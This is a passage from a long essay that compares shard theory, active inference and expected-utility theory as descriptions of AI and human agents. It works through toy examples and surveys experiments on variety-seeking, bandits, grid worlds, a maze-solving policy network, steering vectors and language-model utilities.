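That assumption matters a lot. If our agent gets a tool for rewriting its own values in room 1, where only its diamond shard is active, it may make itself want diamonds everywhere. If it gets the tool in room 2, it may make itself want only dogs. Bales makes a related point about an AI with cyclic preferences that is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, the AI has to leave out one of its own preferences, and the successor might then spend resources on outcomes that the original doesn't want. So a push towards consistency doesn't determine which consistent agent will result.

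Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has also worked on how values become more systematic, has a more basic complaint, which is that shard theory is hardly a theory at all, because it mostly restates a common view of neural networks as collections of heuristics. He wants to know how heuristics combine into subagents, and subagents into larger ones that pursue goals more and more consistently. In one of his examples, a person's ordinary concern for other people grows into a commitment to utilitarianism. He thinks shard theorists are so eager to rebut the picture of the rational utility maximizer that they neglect the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them.

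Another participant argued that shard theory explains little about how simple rules, such as going towards a diamond if one is nearby, become shards with beliefs and desires that negotiate with one another, and that it therefore just moves the original mystery inside the agent's head.

Pope, Turner and colleagues offer part of an answer. A baby that turned towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice would get neither, so training should penalize such dithering. They describe what replaces it as a kind of bidding, in which each shard supports the plans that would have led to reward in the past. This explains the pressure to follow one plan at a time, but not why the same shard should win the bidding in both rooms, which a utility function over holdings would require. Turner told Ngo that he had written about the question but got stuck and burned out before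 getting past the basics, and then turned to experiments.

### A forecast is not a translation

Even if Turner is right that most shard agents become utility maximizers, that would not make today's shard agent equivalent to one. A translation has to predict what the agent does now, including whether it buys the dog in advance. If the dog shard is still inactive in room 1, the utility function that the agent may adopt later gives the wrong prediction.

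The forecast also loses information. The same two shards can lead to a utility function that favours diamonds, one that favours dogs or one that values both equally, depending on where the agent reflects and how its shards bargain. Many different sets of shards could also end in the same function, so we could not recover the original shards and their weights from it.

Some of that missing information matters to shard theorists. Pope said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) that one reason to study how human values form is to learn how they might change, and whether people would endorse the changes on reflection. If an agent in room 1 rewrites itself to want only diamonds, the new arrangement gets the highest possible score under its final utility function. To see that the rewrite took no account of the dog shard, we need a description of the agent before the change.

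## Can shard theory and active inference be translated into each other?

Nobody seems to have published a formal mapping between shard theory and active inference. The closest is an exchange of comments from June 2022 under the post *announcing the alignment of complex systems research group*. In it, Pope illustrated shard theory with a three-layer network trained by reinforcement learning. Whether we call the network one agent or three agents that pass messages, training works the same way. If each layer is good at one task, and each reward changes only the layer responsible, a layer that never gets updated for solving maths problems won't come to value solving them. Real networks are less tidy, so Pope pictured shards as dense regions in a continuous spread of these specialised computations.

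Jan Kulveit, who leads the research group, replied that shards seemed to him "basically the same thing" as the "agenty subparts" in his earlier model of the mind, and as what Friston calls fixed priors. A fixed prior is a prediction that evidence cannot revise, such as the body's prediction of its own temperature. Kulveit objected to Pope's description of shards as a training failure that leaves a system with goals other than those it was trained for. He sees them as a practical way for evolution to encode in a predictive brain which states are valuable.

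The two theories have a common source, since according to CHAI, Pope and Turner started from predictive processing as well as reinforcement learning. But fixed priors are a poor match for shards, which training creates and keeps changing. Kulveit described a closer match in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), where he explained how a fixed prior about body temperature leads to other beliefs. A person learns that she usually wears a jacket when it is 10 degrees outside. Going out in the cold then activates the prediction that she will have a jacket on, and she picks one up. This belief is learned, depends on context and works like a goal.

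### Shards as preferences that depend on context

Kulveit's jacket suggests a candidate for a translation. Give the agent a hierarchical generative model, in which an upper level infers the context c and a lower level holds a preference distribution for that context. Each shard i contributes its own distribution Cᵢ, and the agent multiplies them:

C(x | c) ∝ Π Cᵢ(x)^wᵢ(c)

The exponent wᵢ(c) is the shard's activation in that context. If we build each Cᵢ from the shard's scores by the exponential rule, taking logarithms gives

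ln C(x | c) = β Σ wᵢ(c) uᵢ(x) − constant

The sum is the weighted total of shard scores we used for the agent in the two rooms. Suppose the diamond shard's distribution gives 0.9 to a diamond and 0.1 to a dog, and the dog shard's gives the reverse. An inactive shard has an exponent of zero, so it has no effect on the combined preference. In room 1, where only the diamond shard is active, the combined preference for the diamond is therefore 0.9. In a doorway where the diamond shard is fully active and the dog shard is half active, it is 0.75.

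A shard's activation corresponds to how strongly a preference counts, not to how probable a context is. The probabilities of rival contexts must add up to 1, but seeing a friend with a carton of juice can fully activate both a friendship shard and a juice shard at once.

Conflict is harder to translate, because an active inference agent can combine two distributions in more than one way. If it doesn't know which of two rooms it is in, ordinary probability theory tells it to average the preferences for the two rooms. If both influences apply at once, it can multiply them. Add a third object, a dog collar set with diamonds, and the methods disagree:

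| | Diamond | Collar | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond shard alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Dog shard alone | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Product, each shard at half weight | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Averaging makes the agent take a diamond or a dog, and multiplying makes it take the collar. Shard theory doesn't specify which is right.

The mapping also fails when the agent can choose its context. Suppose it is holding a dog and can wait either in room 1 or in a hallway where no shard is active. Both places score 0 on its shards, so the shard agent is indifferent. In the hierarchical model, the preference for a dog is 0.1 in room 1 and 0.5 in the hallway, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each place. The active inference agent therefore prefers the hallway by 1.6 nats. We can repair this by normalizing once over all pairs of object and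 place, but then the upper level of the model contains preferences about which context to be in, as well as identifying the context.

Some shards favour actions and not outcomes, like the influence that turns the robot's camera in a hallway. These fit better as a prior over actions, which active inference models use to represent habits. The agent then takes an action with a probability proportional to

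E(a | c) · exp(−γG(a))

where E is the habit and γ is the precision. Suppose that the robot's camera has broken and the robot knows that its indications are now random. Looking is then 1 nat worse than walking straight in. With no habit and a precision of 1, the robot looks 27% of the time. If its habit in hallways gives looking 0.9, it looks 77% of the time. This reproduces what we would expect of a shard that outlives its usefulness.

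So a translation of present behaviour looks feasible for simple shards, given a rule for combining them. But it does not account for the information gain in G, which can make an active inference agent pay to see a covered coin. A shard agent will pay only if training has given it some influence that favours looking.

### Where the preferences come from

Shards are defined partly by their history, which the formula above leaves out. Suppose that during training a robot goes to the kitchen 90 times without reward and to the study 10 times, with a reward each time. Reinforcement strengthens whatever led it to the study, but an active inference agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes will come to prefer the kitchen by 9 to 1.

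We could give the second robot a fixed prior for receiving reward. It would then learn to predict reward in the study and go there. But it would be going there to get the reward, and Turner's central claim is that reinforcement need not produce an agent that seeks reward. If we removed the reward and told both robots, the one with the fixed prior would lose its reason to visit the study, while the shard robot might keep visiting until further training weakened the influence that leads it there.

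Kulveit's account of the jacket lies between these two cases. The fixed prior about temperature starts the learning, and the belief about jackets can then guide behaviour without calculating warmth again. Whether the belief would persist after someone discovered that jackets no longer keep anyone warm depends on how the brain stores it.

Beren Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) draws a similar distinction between direct planners, which work out the consequences of their options each time they act, and amortized agents, whose networks have been trained to output a good action without that computation. A direct planner would not need to form shards, which Millidge interprets as loosely coupled subnetworks that each store a previously rewarded behaviour. Shards activate according to how similar the current situation is to those in which their behaviours were rewarded, and they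 compete through something like a softmax.

An agent that computes G for every policy is a direct planner, so it has no parts that correspond to Millidge's subnetworks. Active inference can also be amortized, by training a network to output the policies with low G. Free energy would then describe the training objective, and the trained network might contain shards. Millidge mentions that it could instead split into parts that interpret the situation rather than favour actions, or be one big circuit in which every reward changes everything a little. We couldn't assign a separate Cᵢ to any part of such a circuit.

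### Does the whole agent minimize one quantity?

In active inference, the whole agent minimizes one quantity. Kulveit's earlier post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, instead proposed a mind made of many subprograms. Each tracks a variable such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals an error when the prediction fails. He thought utility functions might describe the subprograms better than they describe the whole person, since the subprograms can get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

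A body with two such parts shows how this can happen. Its temperature is 21 degrees when both parts are off. One part controls heating and predicts 24 degrees, and the other controls cooling and predicts 18. Each part can use up to 10 units of power, and each unit moves the temperature by one degree. Each part minimizes its own squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 per unit of power it uses. Both end up at full power, which leaves the temperature at 21. Each part then has a squared error of 9 and a power penalty of 1, for a total of 20 across both. The total would be only 18 if both were off, so the body as a whole isn't minimizing the sum, even though each part is minimizing its own quantity.

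One commenter objected that a mind of many parts does not follow from predictive processing. As he understood Friston, almost any clump of matter will come to minimize free energy and behave as an agent, so a collection of agents should do the same. The objection is fair if Kulveit meant to derive his subprograms from the theory, but it would not fix the problem with the sum in the example. We can always find some other quantity that fits what the body does, but we could not learn from it how the two parts interact.

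Kulveit has since looked for a theory of such systems. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude that he published in November 2024, he asks for mathematics that describes agents made of other agents, as companies are made of departments and people. It should describe conflict between levels, for example when a company gains agency by taking it from its employees. It should also represent goals and beliefs. He thinks an existing formalism of Garrabrant's represents actions better than it represents these. Finally, it should use the same type of object at every level, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. Active inference appeals to him because it expresses everything as roughly one type, beliefs, and because in its more neural versions predictions and control flow both ways between levels. He doesn't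 claim to have found the mathematics yet.

### Ngo's coalitions

In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (March 2025), Richard Ngo tried to combine the frameworks. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists his work and Kulveit's in the same research area, which it estimates has five to ten full-time researchers.

Ngo criticizes expected utility maximization for treating beliefs and goals as completely separate, although agents build both out of the same concepts. If someone's concept of a person changes, so do her beliefs about people and her goals concerning them. Active inference, as he describes it, avoids the separation by treating goals as very rigid beliefs. Ngo proposes that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents that form beliefs through prediction markets, choose actions through auctions and settle values by voting.

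A betting market among subagents can replace a single set of beliefs. If each subagent bets to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth, the market reproduces Bayesian updating exactly, with shares of wealth in place of the probabilities of hypotheses. For example, two subagents with equal wealth bet on where the mug is. One gives the kitchen a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4, so the market price settles at 0.6. When the mug turns up in the kitchen, the first subagent's share of the wealth rises from one half to two thirds, and the next price moves towards its forecasts. Bayes' theorem gives the same figures for two hypotheses that start out equally likely.

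The auction is closer to the "bidding" that Pope and Turner describe. Suppose a subagent that tracks mugs bids 6 for control of the gripper and one that tracks the battery bids 4. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the mug subagent gets control, pays 4 and has less to spend next time. Under this rule, neither subagent can gain by bidding more or less than control is worth to it. Shards have no such currency. Reward strengthens a shard, and the shard gives up nothing when it wins a contest.

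Voting is the coalition's largest departure from both older frameworks. Majority votes can run in cycles, as on the company boards that Bales describes, and Ngo cites Garrabrant's case against Independence with approval. A coalition with one member could be an ordinary utility maximizer, but we cannot in general translate a larger one back into a single utility function or a single G. Ngo's proposal therefore replaces the older frameworks and keeps some of their results as special cases. It is also a research programme, and it has no theorem that determines what happens when the market, the auction and the vote give conflicting results.

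Commenters on Ngo's essay raised three objections. First, if a goal is any belief that resists revision, then biases, addictions and habits that a person disowns all count as goals. Second, the Jeffrey-Bolker framework also loosens the separation between beliefs and goals, so active inference may not be needed for that purpose. Third, anyone unifying expected utility with another theory should specify which version of expected utility they mean, since rejecting Independence removes an axiom that most versions include in some form. The commenter who raised the third objection allowed that it might not matter, because Ngo hadn't built on the vNM axioms.

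The first objection seems the most serious because it concerns the theory's purpose. A utility function is at least meant to rank outcomes by how good they are for the agent. Rigidity measures how hard a belief is to change, and a phobia can be harder to change than a life's ambition. The other subagents might outvote the phobia, but then the vote, rather than rigidity, determines the goal. Kulveit's demand for one type of object also applies here, so the coalition must itself be able to bet, bid and vote in a larger coalition. Otherwise, its votes will produce only a contract.

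### Language models as unusual active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to the language models of that time. In active inference, a boundary called a Markov blanket, made up of sensory states and active states, separates an agent from its surroundings. Kulveit and his co-authors treat training as perception, because the model receives text and adjusts itself to predict it better, and output as action. They count each generated token as a tiny action because people publish the text, carry out plans it contains or feed it to other software, and some of the results end up in later training data.

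The models lacked fast feedback from action to perception. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and what a model did in between hardly affected its successor. The paper lists three ways this feedback loop could tighten: model outputs could enter the next training set, developers could fine-tune on user conversations, or a model could learn continuously from its own interactions.

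Filan pointed out that a model that had only been pre-trained also lacked fixed priors, and Kulveit agreed. Kulveit suggested that fine-tuning partly supplies them by fixing beliefs about what a helpful assistant would write. Filan replied that people could strip the safety fine-tuning from very large models for under $100, which would be surprising if the fine-tuning worked like a drive for warmth. Kulveit agreed that the mechanisms differ, since people have fixed priors from the start and build their whole model of the world around them.

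The description led to several predictions:

- **World models.** Predicting text should be enough for a model to learn about the world behind the text. Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence for this that already existed.
- **Hallucination.** A model should often make things up, because its training text jumps between speakers, years and fictional worlds without warning.
- **Self-awareness.** A tighter loop should help a model recognize itself. Someone watching a building through dozens of security cameras could find herself on the screens quickly by waving a hand.
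- **Changing the world.** A tighter loop should also lead models to act so that the world matches their predictions, even if nobody intends it.

The last prediction needs more than a closed loop. Training adjusts a model to fit its training text. It will reinforce an output for making next year's web easier to predict only if something credits the output with that later success, and training a new model on a new copy of the web doesn't do this. Kulveit and his colleagues partly address this gap by requiring successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another. That might give a model a reason to help its successors predict well, but only if it already cares about future prediction error.

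The paper's picture of passive chatbots is now out of date. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) likens language model agents with external memory and tools to active inference agents, since both compare an internal model with feedback from the world. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again perceives the result of its action within seconds. Whether this fully counts as action is disputed. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) denies that modern language models use actions as reinforcement learning and neuroscience define them, but acknowledges a case for the opposite view, since methods such as ReAct put actions directly into a model's reasoning. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still reserves the closed loop for systems with a body and contrasts them with "offline" AI.

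Filan pointed out that even a chatbot reads back each token it writes. Kulveit compared this to short-term memory that is never stored, because it does not change the model's weights. The weights still mostly stay fixed while people use a model. During training, however, developers now let agents act with tools and adjust the weights according to the results, usually using a reward. So the part of the loop that has closed since 2023 works by reinforcement, the process shard theory describes, and it acts on a network that first learned by prediction.

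## Have experiments told the three frameworks apart?

Nearly all the experiments comparing these frameworks test active inference against some model of reward or utility. Shard theory has no equation for the strength of a shard, so researchers can't fit a shard model to anyone's choices, and evidence for the theory has to come from looking inside trained networks. Every comparison depends on how good the rival model was. Active inference can easily beat a utility model that assigns no value to variety, or a reward maximizer that can't plan to use what it learns.

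### Do people want variety for its own sake?

Active inference scores a plan partly by the entropy of its outcomes, so it predicts that people will favour a more varied lottery when the prizes are about equally good. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 20 hungry students in Salzburg. Each student chose 300 times between two sets of one to four different snacks, knowing that at the end they would get one snack, drawn at random from one of the sets they had chosen. The researchers used six snacks from the middle of each student's ranking. In half the trials, the two sets had nearly the same expected utility but different numbers of snacks. A pure utility maximizer would then choose almost at random, whereas an active inference agent would lean towards the larger set, because four equally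 likely snacks have an entropy of 1.39 nats and a single snack has none.

Most of the students favoured variety. In a regression that controlled for expected utility and attitudes to risk, entropy had a positive effect for 16 of the 20, and the effect was significant for 14. Three students avoided variety, with a significant negative effect.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted an active inference model to each student's choices, both with its entropy term and without it. Removing the term leaves expected utility. They scored the two versions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. Active inference scored better for 15 students. Its total advantage was 276 points, but 182 came from one student. The researchers' own comparison, which limits the influence of such outliers, still strongly favours active inference. However, this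 result depends on estimating a separate precision for each student. When they gave everyone the same precision, the utility version's total was about 5 points better.

They also looked at trials in which active inference gave one option a probability of at least 70% and the utility version gave it at most 55%. Students chose that option 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence for active inference because both versions had already been fitted to these same choices.

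The experiment may not have tested the strongest rival to active inference, because its utility model assigned a value to each snack but none to variety itself. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a bonus for entropy, but argue that the bonus would be ad hoc, whereas active inference requires it. That is a fair argument about which theory explains more, but the choices alone can't decide between active inference and a utility theory with the bonus. The researchers also describe the preference for variety as keeping one's options open, but that description fits the snack draw no better than it fitted the robot's random button.

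Another, simpler explanation is that the students just liked fuller sets. All the snacks in a set were equally likely, so entropy always rose with the number of snacks, and either preference would have led to similar choices. Unequal odds would separate the two explanations. For example, one set could have four snacks with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and another could have two snacks at 50% each. Someone who likes fuller sets would prefer the first, while someone who seeks entropy would prefer the second, which has 0.69 nats of entropy compared with 0.17 for the first.

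In a control experiment, 19 other people chose between sets of colours and then saw one colour from their chosen set on the screen for four seconds. They also favoured the larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues consider this outside the domain of classical utility theory because the colours had no explicit value. But utilities can apply to anything a person has preferences about, and people might well prefer variety after looking at coloured squares for half an hour.

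*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports an earlier experiment in which Schwartenbeck's group made the same comparison with 24 people. Active inference explained more of the variance than expected utility for 21 of them, but the margin was small. The overall R² was 0.81 for active inference and 0.78 for expected utility, so expected utility alone accounted for most of what people did.

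### What draws people to explore?

Entropy is only one of the terms that separate the frameworks. The other is information gain, and here the human evidence is more mixed.

Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, re-analysed four public datasets from a standard experiment on planning. The participant makes a first choice that usually leads to one of two second stages but occasionally to the other, then makes a second choice that may earn a reward. Suppose the participant reaches the less likely stage and wins. A simple learner would repeat the first choice, but someone with a model of the task would switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning stage more often. Active inference described behaviour better in the two datasets with more signs of model-based planning and directed exploration. Its advantage there could come from the curiosity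 term, the planning or both.

Such comparisons often let the strength of curiosity vary from person to person. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, for example, compares an active inference model with five free parameters to a model-free reinforcement learning model with two and a model-based one with three. Three of the active inference model's parameters scale the terms of the expected free energy, so they determine how much a participant cares about reward, about learning the reward probabilities and about finding out the hidden state. The standard formula fixes the weights of these terms. Once the weights are free, a participant with no curiosity also counts as an active inference agent. BIC penalizes the extra parameters, but a good score can't show that the right balance between the terms came from the theory rather than the fitting.

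*Novelty is not surprise* conflicts more directly with active inference. Participants searched an environment with traps for a rewarding state that they knew existed. A model that seeks novelty explained their behaviour better than models that explore at random, start with optimistic values, or seek uncertainty or surprise. A state is novel if the participant has rarely or never visited it. A novelty seeker will go to such a state even if it is certain how to get there and would learn nothing from the transition about how the environment works.

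This counts against one kind of information gain, but not necessarily all kinds. If an active inference agent's model includes the unknown location of the reward, visiting a new state is informative because the reward might be there. A reward maximizer that keeps track of where the reward could be also has a reason to look there. The paper suggests that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if participants had to draw an accurate map.

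*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that people searching for money explored too much and were drawn to new parts of the environment even when this didn't help them. This is evidence against modelling people as well-informed reward maximizers. But in the paper's fitted model, the weight people give to novelty relative to money depends on how optimistic they are about finding a larger reward. An economist could therefore keep utility maximization and say that people's beliefs are too optimistic. Here again, the same behaviour can be explained by different combinations of beliefs and desires, and we could narrow the options only by measuring people's expectations separately, for example by asking them to bet on whether a larger reward exists.

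### A frozen lake that changes

Researchers know exactly what a simulated agent believes and wants, so it should be easier to see why one agent does better than another. Sajid and colleagues compared simulated agents in the paper that introduces the formulas we used for the robot and the mug. They used a small version of FrozenLake, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. An agent crosses a grid of nine squares to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The two possible layouts differ only in that the frisbee and the hole swap places. Reaching the frisbee scores 100 and anything else scores 0.

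They ran each agent 200 times for 500 episodes, once with a fixed layout and once with a layout that switched five times. Two of the agents used Q-learning, a model-free method. A third used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which keeps probabilities for how the environment works and plans with them. These are the average scores:

| Agent | Fixed layout | Switching layout |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
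| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference with no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The scores in the last column differ so much because only the active inference agent's model had an explicit variable for the layout. After one fall into the hole, this agent inferred that the layout had switched and went to the other place in the next episode. Losing five episodes out of 500 would give a score of 99.0, almost exactly what it got. The Bayesian agent counted how often it had found the reward in each place. After 100 episodes with the frisbee in one place, it needed many contrary results before its counts favoured the other.

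Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might do just as well. Their other results support this. When they gave the two agents matching rewards and preferences in the fixed layout, the average scores differed by less than half a point whenever reaching the frisbee had a positive value. When they penalized only the hole, both agents avoided the hole and the frisbee and wandered until time ran out.

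The agents did behave differently when there was no reward. An active inference agent that was still learning about the lake explored it without revisiting squares. The Q-learning agent had nothing to learn from and ended up going in circles. The Bayesian agent also kept exploring, but because it chooses actions using random sampling, not because its objective assigns value to information.

### Slot machines

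Curiosity is most clearly useful in the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) used between 10 and 80 machines. In the main tests, one machine paid out 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often than the others, which paid out half the time. The study compared active inference with two leading machine learning methods. Bayesian UCB rates each machine by an optimistic estimate of its payout rate, and optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random estimate for each machine, but never one below that machine's average estimate. All three methods learned from results in the same way, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on the frozen lake.

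The version of active inference that they used for most tests picks the machine with the highest value of

2λμ + 1/(2ν)

where μ is the estimated payout rate, ν is roughly how many times the agent has tried the machine, and λ is the strength of its preference for winning. The second term is an approximation of the information gain.

With fixed payout rates, active inference did better at first and worse later. For 10 machines, it led for up to about 10,000 rounds, but some of the simulated agents had settled permanently on the wrong machine. The formula shows how this can happen with the λ of 0.1 that Marković and colleagues used for this test. Suppose the best machine pays 60% of the time, but after 30 unlucky tries the agent estimates its payout rate at 0.4. Its score is 0.2 × 0.4 + 1/60, or about 0.097. A mediocre machine that the agent knows well scores 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.100. The agent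 stays with the mediocre machine, so it never corrects its estimate of the best one. Bayesian UCB scores each machine by a high percentile of the agent's beliefs about it, and that percentile rises over time, from the 99th in round 100 to the 99.99th in round 10,000, so the agent eventually tries a neglected machine again.

When the best machine changed from time to time, settling on one machine too early mattered less. Active inference beat both rivals whenever the best machine's advantage stayed the same, though its lead shrank as the task got harder. When the payout rates were redrawn at each change, its lead grew with difficulty instead. In one of the easiest conditions, with 10 machines and rare changes, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate version of active inference and tied with the exact one.

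Marković and colleagues picked λ for each type of problem by looking at which values worked well, and raised it to 0.5 for the changing machines. The rivals had no corresponding preference to adjust. More importantly, both rivals are practical rules for balancing exploration against reward, and neither maximizes expected reward exactly. Expected utility theory recommends planning the whole run, taking into account everything the agent might learn. An agent that could do this would do at least as well on average as any of the three if its prior beliefs were right, but nobody could compute such a plan exactly for 80 machines over thousands of rounds.

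### The rocks that nobody checked

Nuijten and colleagues used three grid worlds to test the entropy corrections that separate reward maximization from active inference, with 1,000 episodes for each planner. In their version of Frozen Lake, the agent can switch on a scanner that makes all its later observations almost certain. In RockSample, it can check whether a rock is good before deciding whether to collect it, or it can leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its observations more accurate for one step.

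| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Reward maximization | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active inference planner | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Only the full version checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. All the other versions went straight to the exit. Nuijten and colleagues explain that collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so without a bonus for information there is no point in checking.

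That explanation applies to their reward planner but not to reward maximization in general. Suppose a good rock is worth 1, a bad one is worth −2, both are equally likely, and a check is right 85% of the time. Collecting an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, but checking first and collecting only after a favourable result gains 0.275. Like the utility maximizer in the T-maze, the planner in the table couldn't make its later actions depend on what it would observe. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 to test planners that can do this and that maximize only reward. None of them is among the five planners.

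The earlier active inference planner leaves out the bonus for learning about fixed but unknown features of the world, such as the quality of a rock. It matched the full version in Frozen Lake, where the scanner permanently improves the agent's observations, and did no better than reward maximization in the other two worlds. So two planners that are both called active inference can differ as much as either differs from a reward maximizer.

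### Why a higher score does not separate two theories

These agents' scores depend on what they can represent, how far they plan and how well they approximate, as well as on what they are trying to achieve. For example, if two chess programs both aim only to win, one can play better because it searches further ahead.

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) use active inference to derive an addition to distributional reinforcement learning, a method that learns the whole range of total rewards an action might bring, not just the average. The addition groups similar situations together in an internal representation. Over 19 simulated robot control tasks, their method had the best average rank in each of three sets of tasks. For final reward in the DeepMind Control Suite, for example, its average rank was 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the same method without the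 active inference part.

But Akgül and colleagues point out that their method has no explicit expected free energy and no separate terms for reward and information. They also tried it in a grid world where the agent sees two coordinates. It outperformed the competing methods when a single hidden number determined what happened, and did about as well as ordinary distributional reinforcement learning when no single number did. The gain seems to come from a better representation. Performance was measured by total reward, so they were using ideas from active inference to build a better reward maximizer.

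A low score can also mislead. An active inference agent that gives up 30 units of reward to look at 100 covered coins may be doing well by its own objective. If we grade it on reward, we will record a failure even though its choice matches the theory's prediction. To tell two objectives apart, we need a case in which two agents each carry out their own objective well and still choose differently.

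### A mouse that follows its own map

In the best-known experiment from the shard theorists, Turner and colleagues looked inside a network that another group had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

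*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that track the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers inside the network, laid out like the maze. Overwriting these numbers could send the mouse to a square that had no cheese. The paper measured success by a normalized probability of taking the path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, changing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must contain other mechanisms that the paper didn't identify.

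A mechanism translation needs this kind of evidence. It fits shard theory's claim that several partly independent influences shape behaviour, but it does not rule out the other frameworks, because a channel that tracks the cheese may represent a belief about where the cheese is rather than a desire for it. If we made a utility maximizer believe that the cheese was in the bottom left-hand corner, it would go there with its utilities unchanged, and an active inference agent would do the same with its preferences unchanged.

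We could tell a belief from a goal if the network also used the same information for a second task, such as reporting where the cheese was. Changing a belief should then change both the report and the route, while changing a goal should change only the route. The mouse had a single task, so Turner and colleagues couldn't make this comparison.

Later in 2023, Turner and others applied the approach to language models. They recorded a model's internal activity for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to its activity as it generated text, which shifted the text's tone. Researchers now use such steering vectors widely. Their effects show that a direction in a network's internal activity can influence its output. Shard theory also claims that reinforcement in particular contexts created such influences, which steering a trained model can't establish.

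### Do language models have utility functions?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit allows for some randomness by giving each outcome an average utility and a spread around it. They found that larger models had more coherent preferences.

A fit like this can fail, unlike the function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does, so it is more informative. If all the spreads are equal, a model that prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time should prefer A to C about 95% of the time. If it prefers A to C only half the time, no utilities with equal spreads fit.

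Coherent answers still don't favour utility maximization over shards, because a model made of shards could easily pass the test as long as the context stayed the same. To tell the two apart, we would have to ask the same questions in different contexts. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did something close to this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examines how researchers measure the cultural values of language models. They found that the answers shifted with the way the questions were presented.

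Their result is a problem for inferring a stable utility function from a questionnaire, but it isn't yet evidence for shards. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, we could call this a shard for first options, but that would name the behaviour without explaining it. Shard theory would gain support if the shifts followed from something in training, for example if a model ranked honesty above helpfulness only in the kinds of conversation where its developers had rewarded honesty.

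Another limitation of forced choices is that they impose Completeness, since a model that must answer A or B can't show that it has no preference between them. Even if it could answer "neither", we wouldn't know whether it was indifferent or unable to compare them. To find out, we could improve A slightly and ask again, as with the bundles of diamonds and dogs.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of lotteries with the average utility of their prizes, and found that the gap was smaller in more capable models. This bears on active inference because a bonus for entropy would raise a lottery's utility above that average. But the test measured what models say they would choose, and an agent that acts over many steps might behave differently.

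### Which observations would separate each pair?

**Utility maximization and active inference.** The clearest way to tell these two frameworks apart would be to observe someone who, like the robot with the four buttons, pays more for a random draw between two prizes than either prize costs. Schwartenbeck and colleagues came close to this test by varying the number of snacks, but they compared whole models and did not put a price on the draw. For information gain, the equivalent test is whether someone pays to see a covered coin that affects nothing. The overexploration that Modirshanechi and colleagues observed resembles this, but their participants could still hope to find more money. So none of these human studies shows which framework describes people better. In simulations, the disagreement follows from the formulas, and the only open question is which formula describes a given agent.

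**Utility maximization and shard theory.** The test is whether an agent in one room plans for the preferences it will have in the next, as in the example of the diamond and the dog. The maze network is the closest to a suitable test subject, since its behaviour varied between the cheese and the corner, but Turner and colleagues did not give it a way to commit itself in advance. No published experiment seems to have given a trained network that option.

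**Active inference and shard theory.** The kitchen and study test shows whether training makes an agent favour the outcome that was rewarded or the one that was frequent. Sajid and colleagues have shown in simulation that agents can learn to prefer what happens to them often. Some of their agents, which started with no preferences, kept falling into the hole on the frozen lake and learned to seek it out. But the researchers built those agents to learn that way. Nobody appears to have run the test on a network whose way of learning we don't already know, such as a language model that first learned by prediction and then by reward.

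## Is there a description of agents that favours none of the three?

To compare the three frameworks on one robot, we described the robot in terms of states, actions, observations and probabilities, and sometimes circuits that an engineer could alter. If this vocabulary suits one framework better than the others, it may have biased the comparison. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether rival theories always share a neutral language.

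### Kuhn and Davidson on translation

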